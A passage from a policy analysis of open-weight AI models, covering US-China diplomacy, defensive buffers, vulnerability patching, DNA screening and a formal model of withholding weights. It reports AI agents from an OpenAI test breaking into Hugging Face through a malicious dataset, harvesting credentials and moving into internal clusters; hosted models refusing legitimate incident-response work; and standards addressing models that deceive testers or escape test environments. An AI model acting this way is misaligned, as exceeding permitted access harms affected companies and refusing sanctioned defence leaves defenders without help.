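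But Chinese standards are often recommendations. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* describes the latest safety framework from a national standards committee, which covers models that deceive their testers or escape from test environments. The framework recommends that developers check safety during training but gives no outside evaluator a legal right to watch. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they cover Moonshot's chatbot more clearly than they cover Moonshot publishing its model weights on a foreign website.

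### The Shanghai organisation

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). China has promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity and has outlined about 5,000 training places through regional bodies such as the African Union. The paper also cites a private conversation in which a Chinese official said Beijing wants many more members.

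WAICO members get training and support for using AI, and China gets influence over how they use it. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards that come with them. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up in the last decade to lend to developing countries. A bank can attach conditions to each loan before paying it out, but China has already given away its current models and can attach conditions only to future ones.

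WAICO does not yet seem to limit what anyone publishes, so members have little to breach. Apart from China, its founders mostly use other countries' frontier models rather than supply them. The July announcements stressed openness and wider access, but CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* observes that they did not explicitly commit China to open models. Colville's *AI Under Heaven* interprets Xi Jinping's support for open source as broad enough to let China withhold its most advanced models later. WAICO could still help spread warnings. If researchers found a backdoor in Qwen, for example, it could quickly alert 29 governments, many of which might use the model in public services.

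### The American–Chinese dialogue

The two governments may have discussed open weights before their formal dialogue began. American media reported that the agenda for the May summit in Beijing included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, according to The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). Neither government officially confirmed this.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for alerts about serious AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation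 and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Bessent said the main result on AI was an agreement that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By 28 November neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military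 AI*).

Neither side appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue, and public accounts of the talks since September do not mention open weights. Officials may have discussed them privately, but there is no sign of an agreement. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to addressing open weights, because testing before release is the last chance to act on an open-weight model. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing about powerful AI systems in general in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, argues that an alert channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before a release.

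Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are an unusually good subject for talks between the US and Chinese governments, which distrust each other. Inspecting a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, but researchers in either country can download an open-weight model and test whether it meets an agreed standard. Both governments already test such models. A Chinese government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a small technical working group that could later write shared standards for high-risk models.

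They are right that this would be easier to verify than most promises about AI. If the two countries agreed that no open-weight model should complete more than a certain number of steps in AISI's simulated network attack, each could run the test on the other's models. But inspectors who had only the published weights would find a violation too late to prevent it. The agreement would have to deter violations by penalizing the developer afterward, or give inspectors the model before release. American companies might hesitate to give unreleased weights to a Chinese institute, and Chinese companies would have similar doubts about CAISI. Each institute could instead test its own country's models before release and let the other check the results after publication.

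Loke and Casper also warn that either government might use safety standards against the other. For example, the United States could propose a limit that excluded every leading Chinese model but no American one. A standard based on a test that both countries helped design would be harder to abuse this way.

### Whether one outsider is enough

The main objection to all these agreements is that a single developer that hasn't joined can still release a dangerous model to everyone. The usual reply is that few developers can build such a model. Transpacifica notes that Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the world's up-to-date open-weight language models, so an agreement might need fewer than a dozen members.

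Even a small group has trouble holding together, though. Suppose n developers can build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a probability p of publishing one in a given year despite an agreement not to. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Developers able to build it | If each has a 5% chance of publishing | If each has a 20% chance |
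|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 8 | 34% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

The developers' decisions would not really be independent. Beijing could order all Chinese developers to comply, which would make them act more like a single member. But a developer that published while the rest held back would attract most of the users, so each developer has more to gain from cheating when the others comply.

More developers would also be able to reach a given level of ability as the cost of doing so fell, so an agreement never to publish a model above a fixed level would soon need many more members. An agreement covering only the most capable models at any given time could stay small, but it would delay the spread of each ability rather than prevent it.

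Some agreements lose much less of their value when a developer doesn't join. If Moonshot gave AISI its weights two weeks before publication and DeepSeek did not, software makers would still get two weeks' warning about what Moonshot's model could do. If a good result helped it win cautious foreign customers, Moonshot might accept a fuller test than the one AISI and CAISI gave K3 before its release. Early testing does not keep a capability secret, but it becomes more useful with each developer that takes part.

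### Whether sanctions and engagement undercut each other

A company is unlikely to volunteer its weights for testing by a government that threatens it, but the events of 2026 only partly support the idea that sanctions and engagement are incompatible. Washington threatened sanctions on Moonshot over the summer and still agreed to a dialogue with Beijing in September. It tightened its chip rules only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders still reached their agreement on military AI. These agreements required little of either side, so they do not show that the two governments could agree on limits to publication while the pressure continued.

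Individual developers have not simply withdrawn either. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 to improve its safeguards even though the company was on the Entity List. Blocking a developer's assets would damage engagement more, because American hosts and laboratories might then need the Treasury's permission even to sign a safety agreement with it.

Chip restrictions can also push Chinese developers towards open release. Webster notes that Chinese startups lack the chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users. Distrust of Chinese hosted services has a similar effect. Cheung and Wang report that a product director at Z.ai said the company had to publish its models to enter the American market because people there would not accept its hosted service. The United States has therefore been making it harder for Chinese developers to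 sell hosted access, which they can monitor and withdraw, while leaving them free to publish weights.

American policy on hosting is mixed too. In late October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, although Microsoft had already made R1 available to its cloud customers (Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026)). A government can reasonably be stricter about its own computers than about private ones, but a Chinese developer would struggle to tell from these decisions whether better safeguards would lead to better treatment.

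BIS could make that connection clearer by approving some chip licences under its November rule only if the company renting the computing lets outside experts test its models before it publishes them. Moonshot reportedly fears losing its overseas computing, so it would have a strong reason to accept, and BIS could refuse later licences if Moonshot broke the agreement. But the same chips would help Moonshot build its next model sooner, which is a disadvantage for Washington.

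## Adaptation: using the time before a capability spreads

Release rules, chip controls and agreements between developers can often only delay the next dangerous model. The value of a delay depends on what hospitals, software makers and laboratories do with it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this work adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and who has it.

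### From capability to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, that use causes an initial harm, and wider losses follow, which they call the impact. Release rules and trained refusals act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence lowers the chance that it succeeds, and remedy limits the losses if it does.

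Suppose a ransomware crew with a copy of Kimi K3 wants to lock a hospital's computers. Police cooperation across borders is a form of avoidance, because the threat of arrest may deter some of the crew. Keeping staff contact details private is another, since the crew needs them to send convincing fake emails. If the crew goes ahead anyway, the hospital's defence depends on whether it has installed its updates and trained its staff to recognise such emails. If the crew still gets in, backups and a rehearsed plan for restoring the system could cut patients' wait from weeks to hours.

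The same stages apply to biological misuse, though Bernardi and colleagues do not work through an example. Someone with little training might use a model to plan how to make a pathogen. Carrying out the plan still requires physical material, so a company can stop it at the avoidance stage by refusing to make the DNA. If the person obtains the material and releases the pathogen, the initial harm is the first infections, which masks, cleaner indoor air and existing immunity can reduce. Remedy then means detecting the outbreak, treating the sick and producing a vaccine before millions of people catch the disease.

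Measures at different stages multiply one another's effect. If attackers make N attempts a year, each with a probability p of success and an average loss L when it succeeds, the expected yearly loss is

N × p × L

With 20 attempts, a 10% chance of success and a loss of $10 million per success, the expected loss is $20 million. If separate measures each halve one of these numbers, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million, an eighth of the original. This is somewhat optimistic, because attackers who find one hospital well defended may attack another. The calculation also suits ransomware much better than pandemics, where a single success could cause nearly all the harm.

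### Two ways to lengthen the buffer

Toner calls the time available for this work the adaptation buffer. It runs from a clear warning of a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available.

Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited, targeted delays, which she supports, make it end later, and better forecasting makes it start earlier. She praises companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people with the work of making bioweapons. She thinks there was already a clear warning by early 2025 that models would help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability has been running for more than a year and a half.

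Delaying a capability's spread gives everyone more time to prepare, including people who never heard the warning. A forecast helps only if someone who can fund preparations believes it. But forecasting restricts no one and doesn't need developers' agreement, so a government can act on a forecast even when it has no influence over the companies concerned.

### A buffer of 111 days

In 2026, the buffer for one hacking ability lasted 111 days, from the announcement of a closed model that had it to the release of an open-weight model that also did. Anthropic announced the closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Later that month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. K3 later finished the same attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and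 Moonshot published its weights on 27 July.

How long defenders have depends on what counts as having the ability. The difference between three successes in ten and one in ten could easily be chance. But Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 17 for K3 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On this measure, K3 was closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview, and defenders had more than 111 days before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview.

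The starting date is also debatable. Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in February and saw it get halfway could have predicted that a model would soon finish. Acting on that prediction would have added about two months to the buffer, which is the kind of gain Toner hopes forecasting can provide.

For software, the work to be done in this time is mostly writing and installing patches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. Installing patches takes longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after a year.

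If a software maker learned of a flaw on 7 April and shipped a repair two weeks later, its customers would have had 97 days to install it before K3's release. At the rate Verizon measured for the first 55 days, the share still exposed on 27 July would be

0.5^(97/55) ≈ 29%

But installation usually slows. If it slowed after day 55 to the pace implied by the one-year figure, about 39% would still be exposed. Both estimates assume that someone found the flaw on the first day and that the software's maker fixed it promptly.

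Biological defences take much longer to prepare:

| Task | Time taken | Fits into 111 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average | Yes |
| Fixing half of the flaws that attackers were using | 55 days | Yes |
| Fixing 92% of them | About a year | No |
| Updating DNA screening to catch toxins redesigned by AI | About 10 months | No |
| Authorising the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine after scientists published the virus's genome | Almost 11 months | No |
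| Getting a new American flu vaccine factory ready for a pandemic | Almost 3 years | No |

The vaccine figure makes development look faster than it would usually be, because researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses. The factory is the North Carolina plant that the US health department helped Novartis build from 2009. Nothing suggests that a dangerous biological ability would spread on the same schedule as K3's hacking ability. But if it did, a country would have to rely almost entirely on the vaccines, factories and screening it already had.

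### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use the buffer by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 partners that build or maintain widely used software. Within a month they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which gives vetted security professionals access to a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

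Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that about 91% were real. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, and would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website.

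Repairs came far more slowly. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, carried figures from Anthropic's dashboard on the same date, which showed that Anthropic had told 281 projects about 1,596 flaws and knew of repairs for 97. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs.

Anthropic expected the number of repairs to rise soon, since projects customarily have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. It also thought its count left out some repairs that projects had made without announcing them. Patrick Garrity, who works for the security data company VulnCheck, has tracked the totals since then. The September row below comes from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November row from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming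 Findings* (2026).

| 2026 | Findings in open-source software | Known repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The 90-day period had ended long before November for every flaw that Anthropic disclosed in May, so it no longer explains the low number of known repairs, though unannounced repairs may explain part of it. Comparing the known repairs with all 37,966 findings is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and some of the rest may never have reached anyone who could repair them. The known repairs come to about 3% of the public findings.

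The quality of the reports is also disputed. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports about it did not describe real vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the low number of repairs "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details others need to check its claims. Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have updated would put them at risk. This is a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, but it means outsiders have to rely on the company's own count.

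Large companies have repaired more, according to their own figures. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that more than 9,300 repairs had been released by October, about 7% of all the flaws counted by the partners and Anthropic. The data came from only 33 organisations.

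The availability of people to repair flaws seems to limit progress more than the models' abilities do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for companies to scan their own code, customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws, with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this was fast largely because companies can change their own code without waiting for volunteers.

AI can write some of the repairs too. Bernardi and colleagues cite a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, as an example of preparing early. In the contest's 2025 final, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Maintainers still have to check each repair before sending it to millions of users, so paying them may now do more good than finding more flaws.

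It is harder to tell whether Glasswing has prevented attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. This could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant, or that the programme worked and defenders repaired them before attackers found them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face needed AI for defence in July 2026, when agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset that made one of the company's processing computers run their code. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to separate real threats from routine security alerts.

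To work out what the agents had done, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which contained real attack commands. It first sent this material to hosted models, which Forlini (2026) identifies in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers. It says that its analysis took hours instead of the usual days and that none of the stolen credentials in the logs had to leave its systems.

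Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) concludes that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. This goes further than Hugging Face's own account, in which the company had already detected the intrusion and the open-weight model sped up the investigation. Speed matters because an attacker can keep using stolen credentials until someone cancels them.

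Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own computers before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Defenders could also get approval in advance to use a less restricted hosted model. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). In October Anthropic merged its access programmes into one with three tiers, the first of which covers incident response and malware analysis. A small company under attack might not have time to apply for access, but it could download GLM-5.2 immediately if it had the hardware to run it.

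Nvidia cited the case when it announced an alliance for open security tools. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access to models may help attackers more when they have a strong advantage over defenders. He wants each model rigorously tested before release to determine whether it raises the risk. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, partly agrees. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports his view that the qualities that make open models useful to defenders can also help attackers.

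### DNA screening and vaccine capacity

If Toner is right that the biological warning was clear by early 2025, governments have had far more than 111 days to prepare. She suggested screening DNA orders, among other measures. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This could stop a novice who has obtained a good plan from a model but still needs to obtain the pathogen.

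The Biden administration issued a framework in 2024 that would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders. Companies would at first check stretches of 200 DNA letters, and from October 2026 stretches of 50, which would make it harder to hide a dangerous sequence by ordering it in small pieces. In May 2025, days after the requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar requirement, with proper enforcement. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make screening a legal duty, though European laws often take years to pass and take effect.

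Screening also has technical gaps. In a test described in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The researchers had the advantage of working at a respected university and knowing how to disguise an order, so a novice might have had less success. But a model could explain how to disguise an order, and a buyer needs only one company that fails to notice.

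A project led by Microsoft scientists had a better result. They found that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them, and they told the software's makers before publishing. The fixes took about ten months. When the team published its findings in October 2025, the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. This is a small example of the buffer working as Toner hopes, because defenders were warned early and could prepare while the dangerous details were kept private. It was an easy case, since only a few suppliers had to update their software.

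Vaccine capacity has declined in one respect. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly, and the first widely tested Covid-19 vaccine was one. Officials said the technology's risks outweighed its benefits for respiratory viruses and that they would fund other kinds of vaccine, but switching uses up some of the time available before the capability spreads.

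### Short buffers and slow learners

Toner acknowledges that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent great damage. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, so just letting an existing model use more tokens may improve its results.

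Lasting improvements help with this problem because they do not depend on predicting the next model. If organisations fixed half of their known flaws in 20 days instead of 55, the share still unfixed after 97 days would fall from 29% to about 3%, assuming a steady rate, and the faster pace would help again when the next model appeared. AISI's advice after testing Mythos Preview was similarly general: regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging.

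Another objection is that defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once. In hacking, this is only partly true, because an intruder usually has to get through many steps. An intruder with a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps unnoticed would pass all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95^32). AI agents reduce the defenders' advantage by trying many more routes. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, according to Forlini, but the agents still got in. A successful intrusion need not be a disaster, though, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models that other people download.

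The objection is far stronger for a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Nobody can undo an infection that has spread to other cities, whereas a hospital can restore its records from a backup. Defence and remedy therefore have to be ready beforehand, and avoidance measures such as DNA screening are worth considerable inconvenience to honest customers.

Weak organisations are often the last to benefit. Glasswing's original partners were mostly large technology and security companies. According to HaystackID, a legal data company, power and water utilities and hospitals joined in an expansion in June. About half of the 111 days had passed by then. In September 2025 the US government also stopped funding a centre that warned state and local governments about cyberattacks. The centre now relies on paid membership.

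Giving the best models to large companies can still protect small organisations. A hospital that has never heard of Glasswing gets Mozilla's 271 repairs when Firefox updates itself. But it gets no repairs for an old scanner whose maker has stopped supplying updates. Releasing many repairs at once can also increase the risk to a hospital that installs them slowly, because attackers can study each repair to learn what flaw to look for. The weakest organisations may therefore gain more from money to replace old equipment, or from moving to services that someone else keeps up to date, than from access to a better model.

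Some harms have no known defence. A new pathogen, for example, might spread before people had symptoms and evade existing vaccines and drugs. More time would then help only if researchers found a defence, which they might fail to do. Toner suggests investing in measures that do not depend on knowing the pathogen, such as a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Researchers have pursued both for decades. Masks and other protective equipment already exist and work against many airborne diseases, but a country has to stockpile them in advance. In early 2020, many hospitals ran short of masks within weeks.

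## Prevention and management compared when holders are dispersed

Governments have had to accept the spread of a dangerous capability before. The most familiar case is nuclear weapons in South Asia, where the United States went from punishing the two new holders, India and Pakistan, to working with them in little more than three years. That change depended heavily on who the holders were.

### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

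India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed later that month. Rennack (2002) explains in *India and Pakistan* that American law then required President Clinton to impose sanctions. He had to end most aid and arms sales, oppose loans from international lenders, stop most American bank loans and refuse licences for sensitive exports.

The sanctions began to weaken within two months. In July Congress exempted farm credit, in time for American wheat growers to take part in auctions where Pakistan was a major buyer. In November Clinton used a new one-year waiver to restore some loans and support, and Congress made the waiver permanent in 1999. TIME reported that European countries were undercutting the sanctions. President Bush lifted what remained on 22 September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help after the attacks of 11 September. By the following February the Entity List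 contained four Indian and 20 Pakistani organisations, down from hundreds after the tests.

Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, meanwhile held talks with India and Pakistan for sixteen months. According to South Asian Voices, Washington wanted them to join the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop making material for bombs, avoid long-range missiles and control their nuclear exports. Medalia and Rennack (1998), in *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, had described the option of waiving sanctions in return for specific acts of restraint. Washington got only part of what it wanted. Both countries announced that they would stop testing, but neither has signed the treaty, and the United States eased the sanctions partly for reasons unrelated to restraint.

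Engagement was most useful in a crisis. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and Indian forces fought to remove them. The Arms Control Association's *Avoiding Another Close Call in South Asia* recounts how President Clinton met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July and warned him that Pakistan was playing with nuclear war. Sharif reluctantly agreed to withdraw the troops.

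This diplomacy let Washington manage the danger without removing any weapons. It was possible because there were only two new holders and Washington knew where to find both. Each was also a government that could make promises, order its forces to keep them, and lose loans, trade or territory if it broke them.

It had much less success with a holder outside these conditions. *Managing South Asia's Nuclear Rivalry* (Lavoy, 2003) described a fear that the two weapons programmes would lead to more proliferation from the region. A few months later the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted that he had passed on nuclear technology, and investigators traced his network's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sixteen months of talks between governments had not stopped this private network, which sold centrifuge designs and is the closest parallel in this history to dispersed holders of open weights.

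### The same conditions applied to other holders

Large cloud hosts come closest to meeting the conditions of 1998. They are few, have known addresses, and depend on contracts, chips and banking that a government can threaten to cut off. They can also make and keep an agreement, but only for the copies they run themselves.

A start-up that runs its own copy of Kimi K3 has a registered address and usually obeys the law. But thousands of start-ups may be doing this, and officials often do not know which ones. A government can negotiate with a trade body that represents them, but the trade body cannot make them comply.

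A ransomware crew meets almost none of the conditions. Nobody knows how many crews have copies of a model, and the police may identify a crew only after several attacks, if at all. A crew might promise to leave hospitals alone, but it has no reason to let anyone check. Its members can still fear arrest, unless they live in a country that protects them.

Millions of individuals could hold a smaller model. Most would never use it to hurt anyone, and fear of prison deters many of the rest, but a government cannot bargain with them one by one.

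Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can restrain how states behave even when they cannot stop a technology from spreading. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property, although both kept the ability to do it. Klyman and Piliero also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would let the US government take its complaints about every Chinese host to the Chinese government. It would be much less useful against criminals, because a government can deny knowing them or be unable to find them.

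### Where each policy has an effect

The table compares the policies by type of holder. The entries for a start-up assume that it already runs its own copy.

| Policy | Developer | Large host | Start-up | Criminal group | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rules and export licences | Can stop publication | Can stop private transfers of weights | No effect on its copy | No effect on its copy | No effect on their copy |
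| Chip controls | Slow frontier training | Limit service to some foreign customers | Little effect | Little effect | Almost none |
| Sanctions and prosecution | Strong if it needs foreign money or chips | Strong | Strong once officials know what it runs | Weak in countries that protect it | Deter most people |
| Monitoring | Tests show what its model can do | Host can see requests | Little to see | Visible through a host or after an attack | Visible through a host or after an attack |
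| Trained-in safeguards | Developer decides whether to add them | Host can add filters | Last until fine-tuning removes them | Cheap to remove | Deter casual misuse |
| Engagement | Strong, because there are few | Strong | Possible through trade bodies | Almost none | Little |
| Adaptation | Can give defenders early access | Can repair its own systems | Can repair its own systems | Makes its attacks fail more often | Makes attacks fail more often |

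Most of the strong effects are on developers and large hosts. Adaptation is the main exception, because a hospital that installs its updates is safer even from an attacker nobody has identified. The table also understates a weakness of export controls. Just Security points out that they do little about domestic misuse.

Pressure on the few producers can delay releases. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. The Business Times reports that American defences against distillation have helped delay it, and that the new chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027. Both forecasts come from anonymous sources.

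Defences against distillation and limits on remote computing affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the defences against distillation to be felt sooner, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Limits on remote computing affect the large first stage of training that a new flagship needs. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says the effect will vary by company, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

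Anyone who already has GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro can keep using it during these delays. A government can influence the next model by pressuring about a dozen companies, but to control a model that has already been released, it would have to find everyone who downloaded it.

Pressure on producers can also change what they build. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have adapted to hardware limits by making their algorithms more efficient. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models of 2 to 3 trillion weights with only 750 billion. Stored at 4 bits each, 750 billion weights take up 375 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight H100s, whereas 3 trillion would need three such servers. If the company's claim is right, more people could run a model of that standard once they had the weights. The November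 chip rule was only a few days old, so it cannot have caused this gain in efficiency, but years of earlier controls may have contributed.

### A model of whom withholding delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks when publishing a dangerous model's weights is better than keeping the model behind a controlled service. The answer depends on how long withholding the weights would delay attackers compared with defenders.

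Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, have other ways to get an equivalent capability, including theft, distillation and foreign models. Defenders may have fewer alternatives. Opportunists misuse a model if it is easy to get but do not go to much trouble to find one.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C, B | Controlled access, and broad release of the weights |
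| S, D | Sophisticated adversaries, and defenders |
| λ_S, λ_D | Yearly rate at which each group would get an equivalent capability under controlled access; the average wait is 1/λ years |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate, which gives later harm less weight |
| q_S, q_D | Capability the model adds for adversaries and for each defender |
| n_C, n_B | How widely defenders take part under each policy |
| η | Extra protection from wider participation |
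| d_C, d_B | Total defensive capability, q_D + ηn |
| α, β | Harm that a unit of adversary capability causes, and harm that a unit of defensive capability prevents |
| m_C, m_O | Yearly harm by opportunists under controlled access, and under release without safeguards |
| δ, f | Share of m_O that removable safeguards prevent, and share of defensive capability they cost |
| b_C, b_B | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition |
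| I_C, I_B | One-time losses that nobody can undo |
| h̄ | Yearly harm that occurs under either policy |

If an adversary gets a substitute after T years, it has the capability for the rest of the future. Commey assumes that the chance of getting one stays constant over time. Averaged over all possible waits, the adversary then has the capability for a share of the discounted future equal to

F(λ_S) = λ_S / (λ_S + ρ)

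and the same formula with λ_D applies to defenders. The yearly harm under controlled access is therefore

h̄ + αq_S F(λ_S) − βd_C F(λ_D) + m_C

With broad release, everyone has the capability from the start, so the yearly harm is

h̄ + αq_S − β(1 − f)d_B + (1 − δ)m_O

The derivation is easier to follow if everything except the effect on sophisticated adversaries goes into one term, G. This is the net yearly gain from release through better defence and other benefits, after subtracting extra opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss:

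G = (b_B − b_C) + β[(1 − f)d_B − d_C F(λ_D)] − [(1 − δ)m_O − m_C] − ρ(I_B − I_C)

Release also gives sophisticated adversaries the capability during the time they would otherwise have spent waiting. That costs αq_S[1 − F(λ_S)] a year, so release is better when

G > αq_S[1 − F(λ_S)]

Dividing by αq_S and rearranging gives F(λ_S) > θ, where

θ = 1 − G/(αq_S)

Replacing F(λ_S) with λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) and solving for λ_S gives Commey's threshold:

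λ_S > ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is thus the share of the discounted future for which adversaries must be going to have the capability anyway before release becomes the better policy. If θ is 0.6 and ρ is 0.5 a year, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4, or 0.75 a year. Release is better if adversaries would wait less than 1/0.75 years on average, which is 16 months. Controlled access is better if they would wait longer.

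The discount rate in this example is high, since harm a year away counts only about 61% as much as harm today. The wait would be almost 23 months with the same θ and the rate of 0.35 that Commey uses in a fuller version of the model.

### Offence, defence and losses nobody can undo

The threshold is very sensitive to the balance between offence and defence, which Commey measures as α/β. Suppose αq_S, the yearly harm sophisticated adversaries would do with the model, is 1. Release adds 0.5 a year in protection and 0.2 in other benefits. It also adds 0.2 a year in opportunistic misuse and causes a one-time irreversible loss of 0.2, equivalent to 0.1 a year at this discount rate. G is then 0.4 and θ is 0.6, as before. Each of the other rows below changes one of these numbers.

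| Case | θ | Threshold per year | Release is better if adversaries wait less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.75 | 16 months |
| Adversaries do half as much harm | 0.2 | 0.125 | 8 years |
| Adversaries do twice as much harm | 0.8 | 2 | 6 months |
| Release adds half as much protection | 0.85 | 2.8 | 4 months |
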